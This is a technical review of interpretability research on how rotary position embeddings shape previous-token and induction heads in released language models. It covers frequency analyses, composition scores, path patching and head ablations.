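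In several heads outside the first layer, the queries are much closer to constant than the keys. In Llama's L14H26, for example, the queries need one dimension to reach 95%, while the keys need 23. The sum-of-cosines formula assumes that both are constant, so it should describe Gemma's L0H7 better than Llama's L14H26.

In Llama, groups of four heads share one set of keys, so the attention patterns of heads in the same group can differ only because of their queries. L0H0 and L0H2 are in the same group, but L0H2 attends mainly to the previous token, while L0H0 spreads its attention widely enough to pass the threshold at every offset from 1 to 4.

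Measurements on first-layer heads show how much Qwen depends on its bias vectors. Cheng and colleagues tested how strongly each token embedding aligns with a single direction of the query matrix, leaving out any bias. That direction accounts for 95% of a typical query's squared norm in Gemma's L0H7 and 86% in Llama's L0H2, but only 26% in Qwen's L0H6, where the figure for keys is 17%. With the bias vectors included, the Qwen head's queries are 91% along one direction and its keys are 99.9%.

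The paper's conclusion and appendix both treat the biases as relatively large, although one sentence describes them as smaller than the token-dependent part. Only relatively large biases are consistent with the figures above. A bias can give a Qwen head in any layer a constant direction without help from earlier layers. A weight analysis that uses only the query and key matrices would therefore miss much of what produces the previous-token pattern in Qwen.

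Cheng and colleagues also measured frequency use in these heads by how much each pair's contribution changes from one key to another, so a pair that adds the same amount for every key gets no credit. In Qwen2.5, pairs 1 to 42 of 64 varied more than the slowest 22. They call pairs 22 to 42 medium-frequency, but in Llama 3 this band has wavelengths from about 470 to 28,000 tokens. The slowest pairs in the band barely rotate over a short text, so "medium-frequency" covers pairs that can do very different things.

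They also found faint diagonals at offsets between 500 and 5,000 in Llama and Qwen, using a much lower threshold of 0.001, which is five times the weight a token would get under uniform attention over 5,000 tokens. Many of the heads have several such offsets. Qwen's L0H7, for instance, passes the original threshold at offsets 1 and 2 and the lower one at several offsets between 912 and 939. The distant peaks could occur where the faster pairs nearly realign. If so, the peaks would be side effects of a short-range pattern rather than a way to retrieve distant text.

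### Swapping tokens to separate position from content

A fixed-offset score can miss heads that use position and content together. Urrutia and colleagues address this by rearranging the earlier tokens of a text. A head acts positionally if its attention score at each position stays the same whichever token is there, and symbolically if each token keeps its score wherever it moves. An ideal previous-token head is positional, while an induction head should match symbolically.

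They prove that a head can be close to both only if its scores are nearly equal. Let P be the average squared change in the score at a fixed position when a rearrangement brings another token there, and let S be the average squared change in a token's score when the token moves. Then, for the scores λ of all positions before the query,

Var(λ) ≤ P + S.

This is because the difference between the scores of token A at position 3 and token B at position 8 can be split into two changes. Replacing A with B at position 3 changes the score by an amount that counts towards P, and then moving B to position 8 changes it by an amount that counts towards S. If both changes are usually small, the original scores cannot differ much. If P and S are both zero, all the scores are equal and attention is uniform over the earlier tokens. A head can also be neither positional nor symbolic, like the apostrophe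 head in Gemma.

Urrutia and colleagues measured behaviour in released models using prompts with 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one of the people. They swapped pairs of statements and compared the attention on each before and after the swap. The positional score is high if the attention stays at the same positions, and the symbolic score is high if it moves with the statements. Both scores are cosine similarities, averaged with more weight on swaps between statements that had received very different amounts of attention.

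These scores separate the two behaviours less sharply than the theorem does. Suppose a purely positional head gives one statement twice as much attention as another. After the swap, the ratio is still 2:1, so the head's positional score is 1. Its symbolic score is the cosine similarity of (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is 0.8. With a ratio of 10:1, the symbolic score would be about 0.2. A head can therefore score high on both when its attention is mildly uneven, as well as when it is uniform.

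In Gemma-2-2B, early layers were more positional and later layers more symbolic, which matches the order of the two heads in an induction circuit. Behaviour was mostly symbolic when the question was about the first statement, and gradually became more positional as the target moved towards the end. A head's scores therefore describe its behaviour on a particular prompt rather than a fixed property of the head.

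Urrutia and colleagues then treated each rotary pair as a separate two-dimensional head and scored it alone. Gemma-2-2B, two Llama-3.2 models (1B and 3B) and two Qwen2 models (0.5B and 1.5B) showed the same broad progression:

| Frequency of the pair | Behaviour of the pair alone |
|---|---|
| Low | Symbolic |
| Moderately high | Positional |
| Highest | High on both scores, with nearly uniform attention |

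One head in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B shows that a head can have nearly constant keys on some pairs while matching content on others. Most of its key length is on the slowest pairs, and the rest is spread over a wide range of intermediate ones. On a pair that behaves positionally, its keys cluster in one direction, as keys did in the single-head model that Urrutia and colleagues trained on the index task.

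### Why the fastest pairs can look uniform

The last row of the table seems to conflict with the finding that Gemma 7B's previous-token head uses the fastest pairs, but the design of the swapping test can explain much of the difference. The fastest pair rotates 1 radian per token, or one full turn every 6.3 tokens. A statement such as "Alice likes the color Red", with its line break, takes about six tokens, so averaging over it covers almost one full turn and reduces the wave to about 5% of its original height. A pattern that changes sharply between tokens can therefore look flat when averaged over statements.

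The test also measures attention from the wrong position to detect a previous-token head. It measures from the end of the prompt, after the question, so the previous token is never inside one of the swapped statements. Scoring each rotary pair alone also removes the combined effect of the frequencies that makes offset 1 stand out. In heads where the fastest-rotating pairs have small norms, their scores are close to zero at every position, which also makes attention nearly uniform.

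The two results are compatible because a fast pair can help several others pick out the previous token, yet be no use by itself for choosing between statements hundreds of tokens away. Urrutia and colleagues measured the ability to choose between distant statements, so their "positional" range starts below the very fastest frequencies.

### Slow pairs with a positional role

Slow pairs can also make attention depend on position, which qualifies the split between fast pairs for position and slow pairs for content. In *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) found that many of the longest query and key pieces belong to slow pairs that lower the scores of distant tokens. Jonasson calls such a pair a rotary offset feature if, for the average query and key, it contributes less to the score at every later offset within the context than at offset 0.

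This definition limits both the frequency and the starting angle. Over a context of N tokens, the pair must turn less than once, or its contribution would return to its starting value:

gₘ < 2π/N.

The cosine must also fall at first and not climb back to its starting value before the context ends. With φₘ as the angle by which the query leads the key, this requires

0 < φₘ < π − gₘN/2.

Jonasson measures the angle in the opposite direction and so states the second limit as a lower bound. The table shows how many of the pairs with long keys (an average key vector longer than 6) fall within these limits:

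| Model | Pairs with long keys | Slow enough | Slow enough and within the angle limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 634 | 97% | 88% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,242 | 95% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 640 | 92% | 66% |

The angles are better evidence for a positional role than the frequencies are. Long keys would fall on slow pairs even if those pairs only matched content, but there would then be no reason for the average angle to stay within this limit. The limit allows only about 35% of possible angles, and the observed shares are well above that. The DeepSeek figure rests on less data than it seems to, because 16 heads share each rotary key and the count includes each key 16 times. Llama-2-7B gives the most relevant test because it rotates every dimension, whereas Phi-1 rotates only half of each head and could match content in the other half.

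One Phi-1 head attends mainly to the current token and the two before it. The 13th of its 16 rotary pairs is slow, turning about a third of the way round over the 2,048-token context, and contributes about −35 to the attention score at offset 0. This contribution is almost constant over offsets of up to about 50 tokens, so leaving it out hardly changes the attention pattern in that range. Further back, the faster pairs periodically realign, and without the slow pair the head would attend to some distant tokens. The slow pair's contribution is positive for only two of more than 800 tokens, an end-of-text marker and the first line break, and these receive much of the head's attention.

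Pair 119 of the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B seems to be another example. The query and key pieces that Barbero and colleagues report give a φ of about 127 degrees, just inside the limit of about 132 degrees for an 8,192-token context. For an ordinary token, the pair's contribution falls from −5.3 at offset 0 to about −8.8 at 4,500 tokens, then rises only to −6.6 at 8,000. The start token's contribution stays positive throughout. So this pair, which looks like a stable channel for content, also lowers the scores of distant tokens.

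Evidence from Phi-1 also supports the usual role of the fastest pair. In the heads where this pair has the largest norm, the angle between the average query and key is about one radian, as the previous-token construction requires.

Wu and colleagues give a more general reason to expect models to use slow pairs for position. They prove that if relevant information can lie anywhere up to W tokens back, a frequency of π/W gives the greatest average contrast between the relevant distances and offset 0 without turning far enough to make distances ambiguous. A pair at this frequency makes half a turn over W tokens.

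One experiment tested this with a two-layer, single-head model trained on sequences divided into blocks. Tokens in a block shared a hidden value plus noise, and the model had to predict the token 16 positions back. As the blocks were lengthened from 32 to 2,048 tokens, the average frequency used in the second layer fell roughly as 3.02 divided by the block length, a constant close to the predicted π. The target stayed at the same offset, so the spread of useful information determined the frequency more than the target's distance did.

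An induction head that matches content over long distances benefits from as little positional contrast as possible, a case the theorem does not directly describe. Slow pairs suit both this case and the theorem's, so a large query or key norm on a slow pair could serve either. None of these studies used an induction test to select heads before measuring their frequencies, so the evidence that induction heads in released models match content on slow pairs is indirect.

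Observation also cannot show that a head needs every frequency it uses. The slow pair in Phi-1 is among the longest in its head, yet makes almost no difference to attention over the nearest 50 tokens. Barbero and colleagues caution that Gemma's middle frequencies, whose lengths are small but nonzero, may still matter. A short pair can determine which of two tokens gets more attention when their scores from the other pairs are nearly equal, and several pairs may be able to replace one another. Testing which frequencies a head needs requires changing the rotation inside the trained head, as Cheng and colleagues did by removing groups of frequencies.

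## Tests of K-composition in the weights of released models

The frequency measurements describe individual heads, but K-composition links two heads. Researchers can look for this link in the weights alone, because the weights determine which residual stream directions one head writes to and which ones another head's keys read.

### Ranking the earlier heads

The K-composition score measures the overlap between an earlier head's OV matrix and a later head's query-key matrix, M = W_Qᵀ W_K. Replacing M with its transpose gives the score for Q-composition (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024). Replacing M with the later head's OV matrix gives the score for V-composition, in which the earlier head's output affects what the later head copies.

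A single score is hard to interpret, so Li ranked all the heads in earlier layers by their overlap with each induction head. In the table, 5.2 means layer 5, head 2, counting from zero:

| Model | Induction head | Previous-token head | Rank of its overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 8.6 | 5.2 | 1st of 128 |
| Pythia-410m | 10.9 | 5.2 | 1st of 160 |
| Pythia-410m | 11.14 | 5.2 | 1st of 176 |
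| GPT-2 small | 5.1 | 4.11 | 1st of 60 |
| GPT-2 small | 5.5 | 4.11 | 1st of 60 |
| GPT-2 small | 6.9 | 4.11 | 1st of 72 |

Head 5.2 also has the highest previous-token score in Pythia-410m, 0.95. That score comes from attention patterns and the ranking from weights, so their agreement is good evidence of a link. The three first-place rankings are not independent, however, because induction heads that read similar directions will tend to have the same top-ranked earlier head. Ranks also do not show how far 5.2 is ahead of the second-ranked head. Li reports no such ranks for Llama-3-8B.

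The ranking does not rule out Q-composition either. If M is symmetric, the two scores are identical because M equals its transpose. In GPT-2, heads with higher induction scores tend to have more symmetric matrices, the opposite of what Li had predicted. Li's explanation is that an earlier head has already copied the previous token's identity to each position, so the induction head only has to match content. The ranking was a check on this explanation.

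### What the static matrix leaves out

In a rotary model, M describes the score only at offset 0, except on dimensions that do not rotate, where it describes the score at every offset. Most dimensions in a Pythia-410m head do not rotate.

In the rotating dimensions, the composition score can be high even when queries and keys don't match. Rotation preserves lengths, so if a head's query matrix treats the two dimensions of each rotary pair alike, the Frobenius norm of the product is the same at every offset. The fastest-rotating pair can turn a perfect match at offset 0 into an almost perfect mismatch at offset 3 without changing the norm. Ranking high on this score therefore shows that the induction head's keys read what the previous-token head writes, but not that queries and keys still match at a distance.

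How much this matters depends on how strongly rotation alters the induction head's matrix. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) measures this with a quantity called ρ. At offsets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length, Bento divides the squared Frobenius norm of the matrix's change from offset 0 by the squared Frobenius norm of M. The average of these ratios is ρ. In an idealised head with one rotary pair, a turn of θ gives a ratio of 2 − 2cos θ. The ratio therefore averages about 2 for a fast pair and stays below 0.04 for a pair that turns by at most 0.2 radians.

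Induction heads have low ρ. Across all heads, the rank correlation between ρ and the induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74 in four rotary models. Ranked by ρ, the ten strongest induction heads all fell within the lowest 7% of heads in TinyLlama-1.1B, 14% and 17% in two SmolLM2 models, and 30% in Mistral-7B. Because Bento scored the heads on repeated random sequences, the result also strengthens the indirect evidence that induction heads match content on slow pairs.

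A low percentile only means that rotation alters a head's matrix less than it alters most others. The average is also weighted towards short distances, since seven of the 13 offsets up to 4,096 are 64 or less. All four models lack bias vectors, so the result does not cover Qwen2.5, where biases supply much of the queries and keys. Li's matrices leave out biases too, and a product of two heads' matrices does not account for any MLP or other head that alters the signal between them.

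### Previous-token heads in seven models

Li also compared the query-key matrices of previous-token heads across position schemes. This comparison concerns how the heads find the previous token, not what they pass on.

A symmetric matrix stretches, shrinks or flips vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Other matrices can also turn vectors within a plane, and the eigenvalues for that plane are then complex numbers. Li measures how rotational a matrix is by the size of the imaginary parts relative to the eigenvalues as a whole:

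D = Σ |Im λ| / Σ |λ|

A symmetric matrix scores 0, and one that rotates a plane by 90 degrees scores 1. Random matrices of the kind Li studied score about 0.61. The measure uses the learned matrix M, before RoPE applies any rotation.

For each model, Li took the five strongest previous-token heads and found where their values of D fell among all the model's heads:

| Model | Position scheme | Head width | Median percentile of the five heads |
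|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 64 | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 64 | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 128 | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 96 | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE, 25% of dimensions | 64 | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE, 25% of dimensions | 128 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE, all dimensions | 128 | 79 |

All three rotary models rank above all four others. If position scheme made no difference, the rotary models would take the top three places in one of 35 equally likely arrangements (p = 0.029), which is the smallest p-value possible with these seven models. The separation also held when Li used the top one, three or ten heads, and when any one model was left out. Head width does not explain the separation, since the rotary model Pythia-410m has 64-dimensional heads, as do GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B.

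Seven models is a small sample, and the two Pythia models come from the same family. Counting them as one would leave 15 arrangements and p = 0.067. Only one model uses ALiBi, and only one uses full rotation. The result also depends on the choice of statistic, because the schemes differ only in their strongest heads. When Li used all heads and tested whether D predicts the previous-token score beyond what the antisymmetric share of M predicts, the correlation was positive in the rotary models (0.33 to 0.50), but also in OPT (0.35), BLOOM (0.34) and GPT-Neo (0.20).

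Li suggests that a head with absolute positions can match neighbouring position vectors, which a symmetric matrix can do, while a rotary head uses rotation. However, the rotary heads are only about as rotational as random matrices, with D values of about 0.61. The typical head in the same models has fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45, so the contrast comes from other heads becoming less rotational during training.

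One possible reason is that these heads use only a small part of their matrices. The previous-token heads that Cheng and colleagues examined have nearly constant queries even though their weight matrices span many dimensions. If one shared direction produces most of the pattern, training would probably change the rest of M little from its random initialization. This would also fit Li's small models, in which rotary heads with almost perfectly symmetric matrices still attended to the previous token. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

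Li also related D to the rotary phase, the sine part of each pair's contribution. Heads with a larger share of their rotary content in the phase tended to have higher previous-token scores, with correlations of 0.53 in Pythia-410m, 0.42 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.50 in Llama. Controlling for phase and frequency removed about 98% of D's extra predictive value in Llama as measured by one method, and 70% by another. The first method gave 61% and 38% for the two Pythia models.

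A control test weakens the Pythia result. Li scrambled the pairing of rotary dimensions, which leaves M unchanged, and the scrambled features still removed 31–38% on average. The true pairing did better than the scrambled ones in Pythia-410m (p = 0.039), but not clearly in Pythia-1.4B (p = 0.12). Much of the association in Pythia therefore depends on which dimensions rotate at all rather than on their exact frequencies.

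### A subspace shared by many heads

A previous-token head could have a separate channel to each induction head, or many heads could share one channel. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, tested the second possibility in ten models. GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL use learned absolute position embeddings. The other eight use RoPE: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B, OLMo-7B and a Pythia model with about seven billion parameters.

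Song and colleagues first found previous-token and induction heads from their attention on repeated random tokens. For each pair, they multiplied the induction head's query-key matrix by the previous-token head's OV matrix and computed two scores:

- **Diagonal score.** The average diagonal entry of the product minus the average of all entries, divided by the standard deviation of all entries. A high score means that the link tends to match each vector with itself.
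- **Subspace score.** The cosine of the smallest angle between the main directions that the previous-token head writes to and the main directions that the induction head's keys read.

The diagonal score measures whether a pair of heads preserves a token's identity, which the composition score ignores. It is roughly the product's trace divided by its Frobenius norm. Because the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, the score is closely related to the 2021 eigenvalue test. For heads of width 128, the highest possible value is about 11.3 (the square root of 128), while unrelated random matrices would score close to zero. For their later experiments, Song and colleagues kept pairs that scored at least 2.3, which is well above chance for random matrices but far below a perfect match. The subspace score is a weaker test, because a single shared direction is enough to make it 1.

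In all ten models, pairs of previous-token and induction heads scored higher than random pairs. But Song and colleagues computed these scores at offset 0. They checked offsets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 only in a two-layer rotary model they had trained, where the results were similar.

They then edited the released models and measured how well they copied a block of random tokens on its third appearance:

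| Edit | Effect on copying |
|---|---|
| Swap query-key matrices among the induction heads | Mild loss |
| Replace them with query-key matrices from random other heads | Large loss |
| Swap OV matrices among the previous-token heads | Mild loss |
| Replace them with OV matrices from random other heads | Large loss |
| Let keys read only the shared subspace | Mild loss |
| Remove the shared subspace from what keys read | Large loss |

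For the last two edits, Song and colleagues estimated the shared subspace from the query-key matrices of the induction heads and applied each edit to a quarter of all heads. The subspace had 200 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions in both Llama models, and 50 of 768 in GPT-2. These edits are stronger evidence for rotary models than the scores, because the edited models still apply RoPE when they run.

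The most informative result is that copying survived when keys could read only about 5% of the stream. The damage from removing that subspace is less surprising, because Song and colleagues chose it to contain the directions that induction heads read most strongly. The edit restricts only the keys, so the results fit K-composition, but they do not show that previous-token heads supplied everything the keys read from the subspace.

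The swaps are a weaker test in some models than in others. The selection left only one previous-token head in Falcon-7B, so there was no other head to swap its OV matrix with. In Llama-3-8B, each group of four heads shares a key matrix, and the ten selected induction heads have only five different key matrices, so swaps within a group change only the queries.

The Llama-3-8B selection also shows that heads can share a subspace without having working connections between them. One selected previous-token head is in layer 25, while all ten selected induction heads are in layer 16 or earlier, so it cannot supply any of them. Head 14.26, one of the strongest previous-token heads, can supply the selected induction heads in layers 15 and 16 but not those in layers 5 and 8.

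### Induction heads and a model of human memory

Li and colleagues approached induction heads through a theory of human recall. When people recall a list of words, they often follow one word with a neighbour from the list, more often a later neighbour than an earlier one. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model explains this with a context vector that drifts as each word arrives. Recalling a word brings back its old context, which helps retrieve the words that came after it.

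Li and colleagues showed that the model's equations have the same form as a Q-composition induction circuit, with the context vector in place of a position embedding. They then asked whether the model describes attention in GPT-2, eight Pythia models, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave these language models 100 common words in shuffled order, followed by the same words in the same order, and measured each head's average attention scores from a word's second appearance to its first and to the five positions on either side of the first.

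The memory model fitted the 20 strongest induction heads well, with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. Heads with a good fit were most common in the middle and later layers. In most of the models Li and colleagues tested, removing the best-fitting 10% of heads harmed the use of context more than removing random heads did.

K-composition can produce the same curve, so the fit does not show that these heads use Q-composition. Suppose a previous-token head gives most of its weight to the token one position back and some to the token two back. Its mark then contains the identities of both tokens. An induction head that reads these marks will attend mainly to the token after the earlier copy, and somewhat to the one after that. This reproduces the forward preference even though no head passes a position to another. The memory model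 also fitted a GPT-2 head that attends to earlier copies of the current token and is not an induction head by the usual test. Li and colleagues leave open whether the memory model describes the mechanism in larger transformers.

### Tracing the path between two heads

Path patching tests a connection more directly. It changes an earlier head's output only where it enters one chosen input of a later component, such as a head's keys, and leaves other routes unchanged. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) applied it to GPT-2 small on sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. Two heads that attend mainly to the previous token, 4.11 and 2.2, affected the answer through the induction heads' keys. Patching the queries had no significant effect. On this task, the evidence favours K-composition even in GPT-2, where Olsson and colleagues had described the variant that copies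 positions.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, used path patching on a rotary model, Gemma-2 9B, but studied V-composition rather than K-composition. Their prompts contain sums whose answers are one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and the model has to continue the pattern. At the final equals sign, a group of late heads attends to the earlier answers, as induction heads would. Previous-token heads feed the *values* of these late heads. Ye and colleagues found the same groups of heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B.

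This experiment could hardly have detected K-composition, so its result is not evidence against it. Ye and colleagues replaced activations with those from a prompt of ordinary sums. An equals sign comes before every answer in both prompts, so the replacement activations still carry the information that the answer follows an equals sign. Testing the keys would require a prompt that changes the token before the answer.

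*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the weights of a previous-token head, numbered 4.11 like the one in GPT-2, into smaller components. Some of these components write a signal that the current position follows a name, so the head's output can include the kind of token that came before as well as its exact identity. The analysis does not trace this output into an induction head's keys.

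Fittschen and colleagues ran the closest test in a rotary model. They traced most of one induction head's key in their small model to two previous-token heads. The induction head's query came mainly from the first-layer MLP (51%) and a head that copies the current token (18%). The query therefore also involves composition, in the broad sense, with an earlier head, but that head passes on the current token's identity rather than a position.

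None of these studies isolates the path from a previous-token head to an induction head's keys in Llama, Gemma or Pythia. Li names full path patching as future work, and Cheng and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that earlier research on the induction circuit had neglected RoPE's contribution. A direct test would replace the previous-token head's output only in the input to the induction head's keys, and measure the effect with the earlier copy 5, 500 and 5,000 tokens back.

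## Ablations of previous-token and induction heads in released models

Ablation measures how much a model's copying depends on a given head. Researchers alter or remove the head in a trained model and measure how well the model still uses repetition. Composition scores can identify the earlier head that an induction head reads from, but they don't measure this dependence.

### Removing the sine part of one head's score

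Li designed an ablation specifically for rotary models, which sets the rotary phase (the sine part of the score) to zero in one head of a trained model and leaves everything else unchanged. This makes the head's score symmetric in distance.

The ideal previous-token head of width 64 that uses only its three fastest pairs scores 2.12, 3 and 2.12 at offsets 0, 1 and 2. Without the sine terms, these scores become 2.12, 1.54 and 0.19, so the current token now scores higher than the previous one. At "Dursley", the head would mostly write "preceded by Dursley", and this false mark could do more harm than no mark at all. The change in a real head can be milder. In Pythia-410m's head 5.2, the peak at the previous token flattened.

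Li repeated the ablation for every head in three rotary models and measured the loss on an induction task. In each model, the loss increased most when Li ablated one of the two heads with the highest previous-token scores. The last column shows the geometric mean probability of the correct token, calculated from the loss assuming it is in nats.

| Model | Head | Rank by previous-token score | Induction loss | Typical probability |
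|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 1st of 384 | 0.52 → 2.24 | 59% → 11% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 1st of 384 | 0.56 → 1.11 | 57% → 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 2nd of 1,024 | 0.30 → 0.91 | 74% → 40% |

If the worst-affected head in each model were random, the chance of all three ranking this high would be about one in 100 million. This is good causal evidence that rotation lets these heads find the previous token and that induction depends on them.

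The losses do not support the claim in Li's abstract that the ablation eliminates induction. Uniform guessing among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. Even Pythia-410m, with a loss of 2.24, still copies much of the time. Other heads may also supply information about the previous token, or the altered head may still pass some on.

The ablation changed the loss by less than 0.01 for between 92% and 99% of heads, and its effect was also close to zero for the other heads with previous-token scores above 0.5. A few heads with low previous-token scores had effects of up to 0.17. No induction head had the largest effect in any of the three models. This would be expected if induction heads match content on slow pairs with little initial angle between query and key, because the sine terms of such pairs are small. It could also occur if several induction heads can replace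 one another.

GPT-2 small has no rotary embeddings, so Li instead removed the antisymmetric part of each head's query-key matrix. Removing it from the main previous-token head, 4.11, raised the induction loss by about half, while removing it from induction head 5.1 raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77. The previous-token head was the most sensitive in the rotary models but not in GPT-2. The two ablations remove different things, so their results support only this broad contrast.

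### Whether a layer-0 head comes too early

The strongest previous-token head in Llama-3-8B is in layer 0, yet altering it had almost no effect. Li attributes this to layer 0 being "too early to feed induction". That cannot be right as stated, because a layer-0 head's output reaches all 31 later layers through the residual stream, as Wang explains in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). The previous-token head in the original two-layer model was also in the first layer.

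Other models are counterexamples. Head 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B is in the second of 24 layers, and altering it doubled the induction loss. In the small Llama-architecture model that Fittschen and colleagues studied, the two main previous-token heads are in layers 1 and 4, and the induction heads are in layers 4 to 8. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines small models that fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. In these models, layer-0 heads mark neighbouring tokens for induction heads in layer 1. In a deeper version, some final-layer heads also read the layer-0 heads' output directly.

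Redundancy more plausibly explains the small effect in Llama. Li does not name the layer-0 head, but it is probably 0.2, which Cheng and colleagues measured as the strongest previous-token head on real text. Head 0.0 uses the same keys and also gives the previous token some of its attention, so it could partly replace 0.2.

The most important induction heads may also rely mainly on 14.26. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) found that the head in Llama-3-8B with the highest prefix-matching score is 15.30, one layer after 14.26. Removing the sine terms from 0.2 and 14.26 together would help distinguish these explanations. If the two heads back each other up, the loss should rise by more than the sum of their separate effects.

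### Removing frequencies from fixed-offset heads

Cheng and colleagues altered individual frequencies instead, in heads that attend at fixed offsets of 0 to 4 in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They divided 64 rotary pairs into high (1–21), medium (22–42) and low (43–64) frequencies, then left six evenly spaced pairs unrotated in one band at a time and recalculated the attention. Leaving high-frequency pairs unrotated reduced attention at the head's usual offset in all three models. The reduction was mild for medium frequencies and smallest for low ones.

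The cosine formula suggests why. In an ideal previous-token head of width 128 with base 500,000 and equal heights in all pairs, the six unrotated high-frequency pairs supplied 41% of the previous token's lead over the current one, while the six medium-frequency pairs supplied less than 0.01%. Unless real heads give medium frequencies far more weight, those pairs probably matter mainly for separating the previous token from tokens hundreds of positions away.

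The low-frequency result follows largely from the design of the test. At base 500,000, these pairs rotate by less than 0.0002 radians per token, so stopping their rotation changes little over short distances. The pairs also still add their dot product to the attention score, so a head that uses them to lower every token's score, as in the model that Fittschen and colleagues studied, can still do so. The experiment shows that these heads depend on fast rotation, but not whether they need the slow pairs, which could be tested by setting those pairs' contribution to zero. It also measured only attention, so it does not show how much a model's copying worsens when the previous-token pattern weakens.

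### Removing whole induction heads

Whole-head ablations are less specific to RoPE, but they can show whether heads that pass the induction test affect the predictions of large rotary models. Crosbie and Shutova ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score on 50 random tokens repeated four times. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% (about 10 heads in Llama and 23 in InternLM2) or 3% (about 31 and 69) with average outputs recorded on ordinary text. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

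Some prompts contained groups of letters labelled "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. Others used word pairs, with "Foo" for a fruit and an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture and a profession. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing gives 50%:

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
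|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

On the letter task, removing about ten induction heads from Llama erased most of the benefit of the examples, while removing ten random heads lowered performance by only about five percentage points.

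Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama, blocking this attention in the top 3% of heads reduced accuracy on letters to 58.7%, a somewhat smaller drop than removing the heads caused. In InternLM2, blocking caused the larger drop, with an accuracy of 61.2% compared with 72.5% after removal, possibly because a blocked head redistributes its attention and writes information from the wrong positions, which is more misleading than an average output.

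These tasks require more than the simple induction rule. Each label follows a colon, so a head that matched only the colon would attend to "Foo" and "Bar" labels alike. To choose between them, the heads must also use information about the example before the colon. The ablation therefore confirms that heads with high prefix-matching scores matter, but does not show that they perform these tasks by reading the previous token's identity.

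On ordinary classification tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over having none. When the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences, removing the top 1% of heads from Llama reduced the improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. An exception was hate-speech detection, where removing the top heads reduced Llama's improvement no more clearly than removing random ones. The heads that such ablations remove overlap somewhat with heads that carry a representation of the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that induction heads are distinct from these heads, but that the two sets of scores are correlated in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2.

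*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of zeroing all the induction heads in Qwen2.5 models while they learn to predict synthetic sequences from context. The 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

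Huang and colleagues also removed previous-token heads from a released model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which accepts images as well as text. They ranked heads by their attention on image-labelling prompts and zeroed the top five of each kind:

| Heads zeroed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| Five previous-token heads | 0.65 |
| Five induction heads | 0.58 |
| All ten | 0.56 |
| Guessing | 0.50 |

The order of these results fits the circuit, and removing both groups of heads has little more effect than removing the induction heads alone, as expected if the previous-token heads act through the induction heads. But the test used only 50 queries, so the difference between 0.58 and 0.56 is a single answer, and each accuracy is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. Huang and colleagues also report no random-head control for this test. It is therefore much weaker evidence than the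 Llama results.

Single-head ablations in smaller models give mixed results. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) zeroed the strongest induction head in each of eight small models and compared the effect on copying with the effect of zeroing each of 24 random heads. Zeroing the induction head affected copying more than zeroing any of the random heads in OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, but the effect in the GPT-2 models was weak or not significant. With 24 comparisons, the lowest possible p-value is 0.04. The results do not divide by position scheme, because OPT and GPT-2 both use learned absolute embeddings.

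In Pythia-70m, removing the induction head reduced the copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer reduced it by 2.16, so copying depends on more than attention heads. In Pythia-160m, removing the top induction head barely changed how much harder impossible letter strings were for the model than real words, so the damage was selective, at least on this measure.

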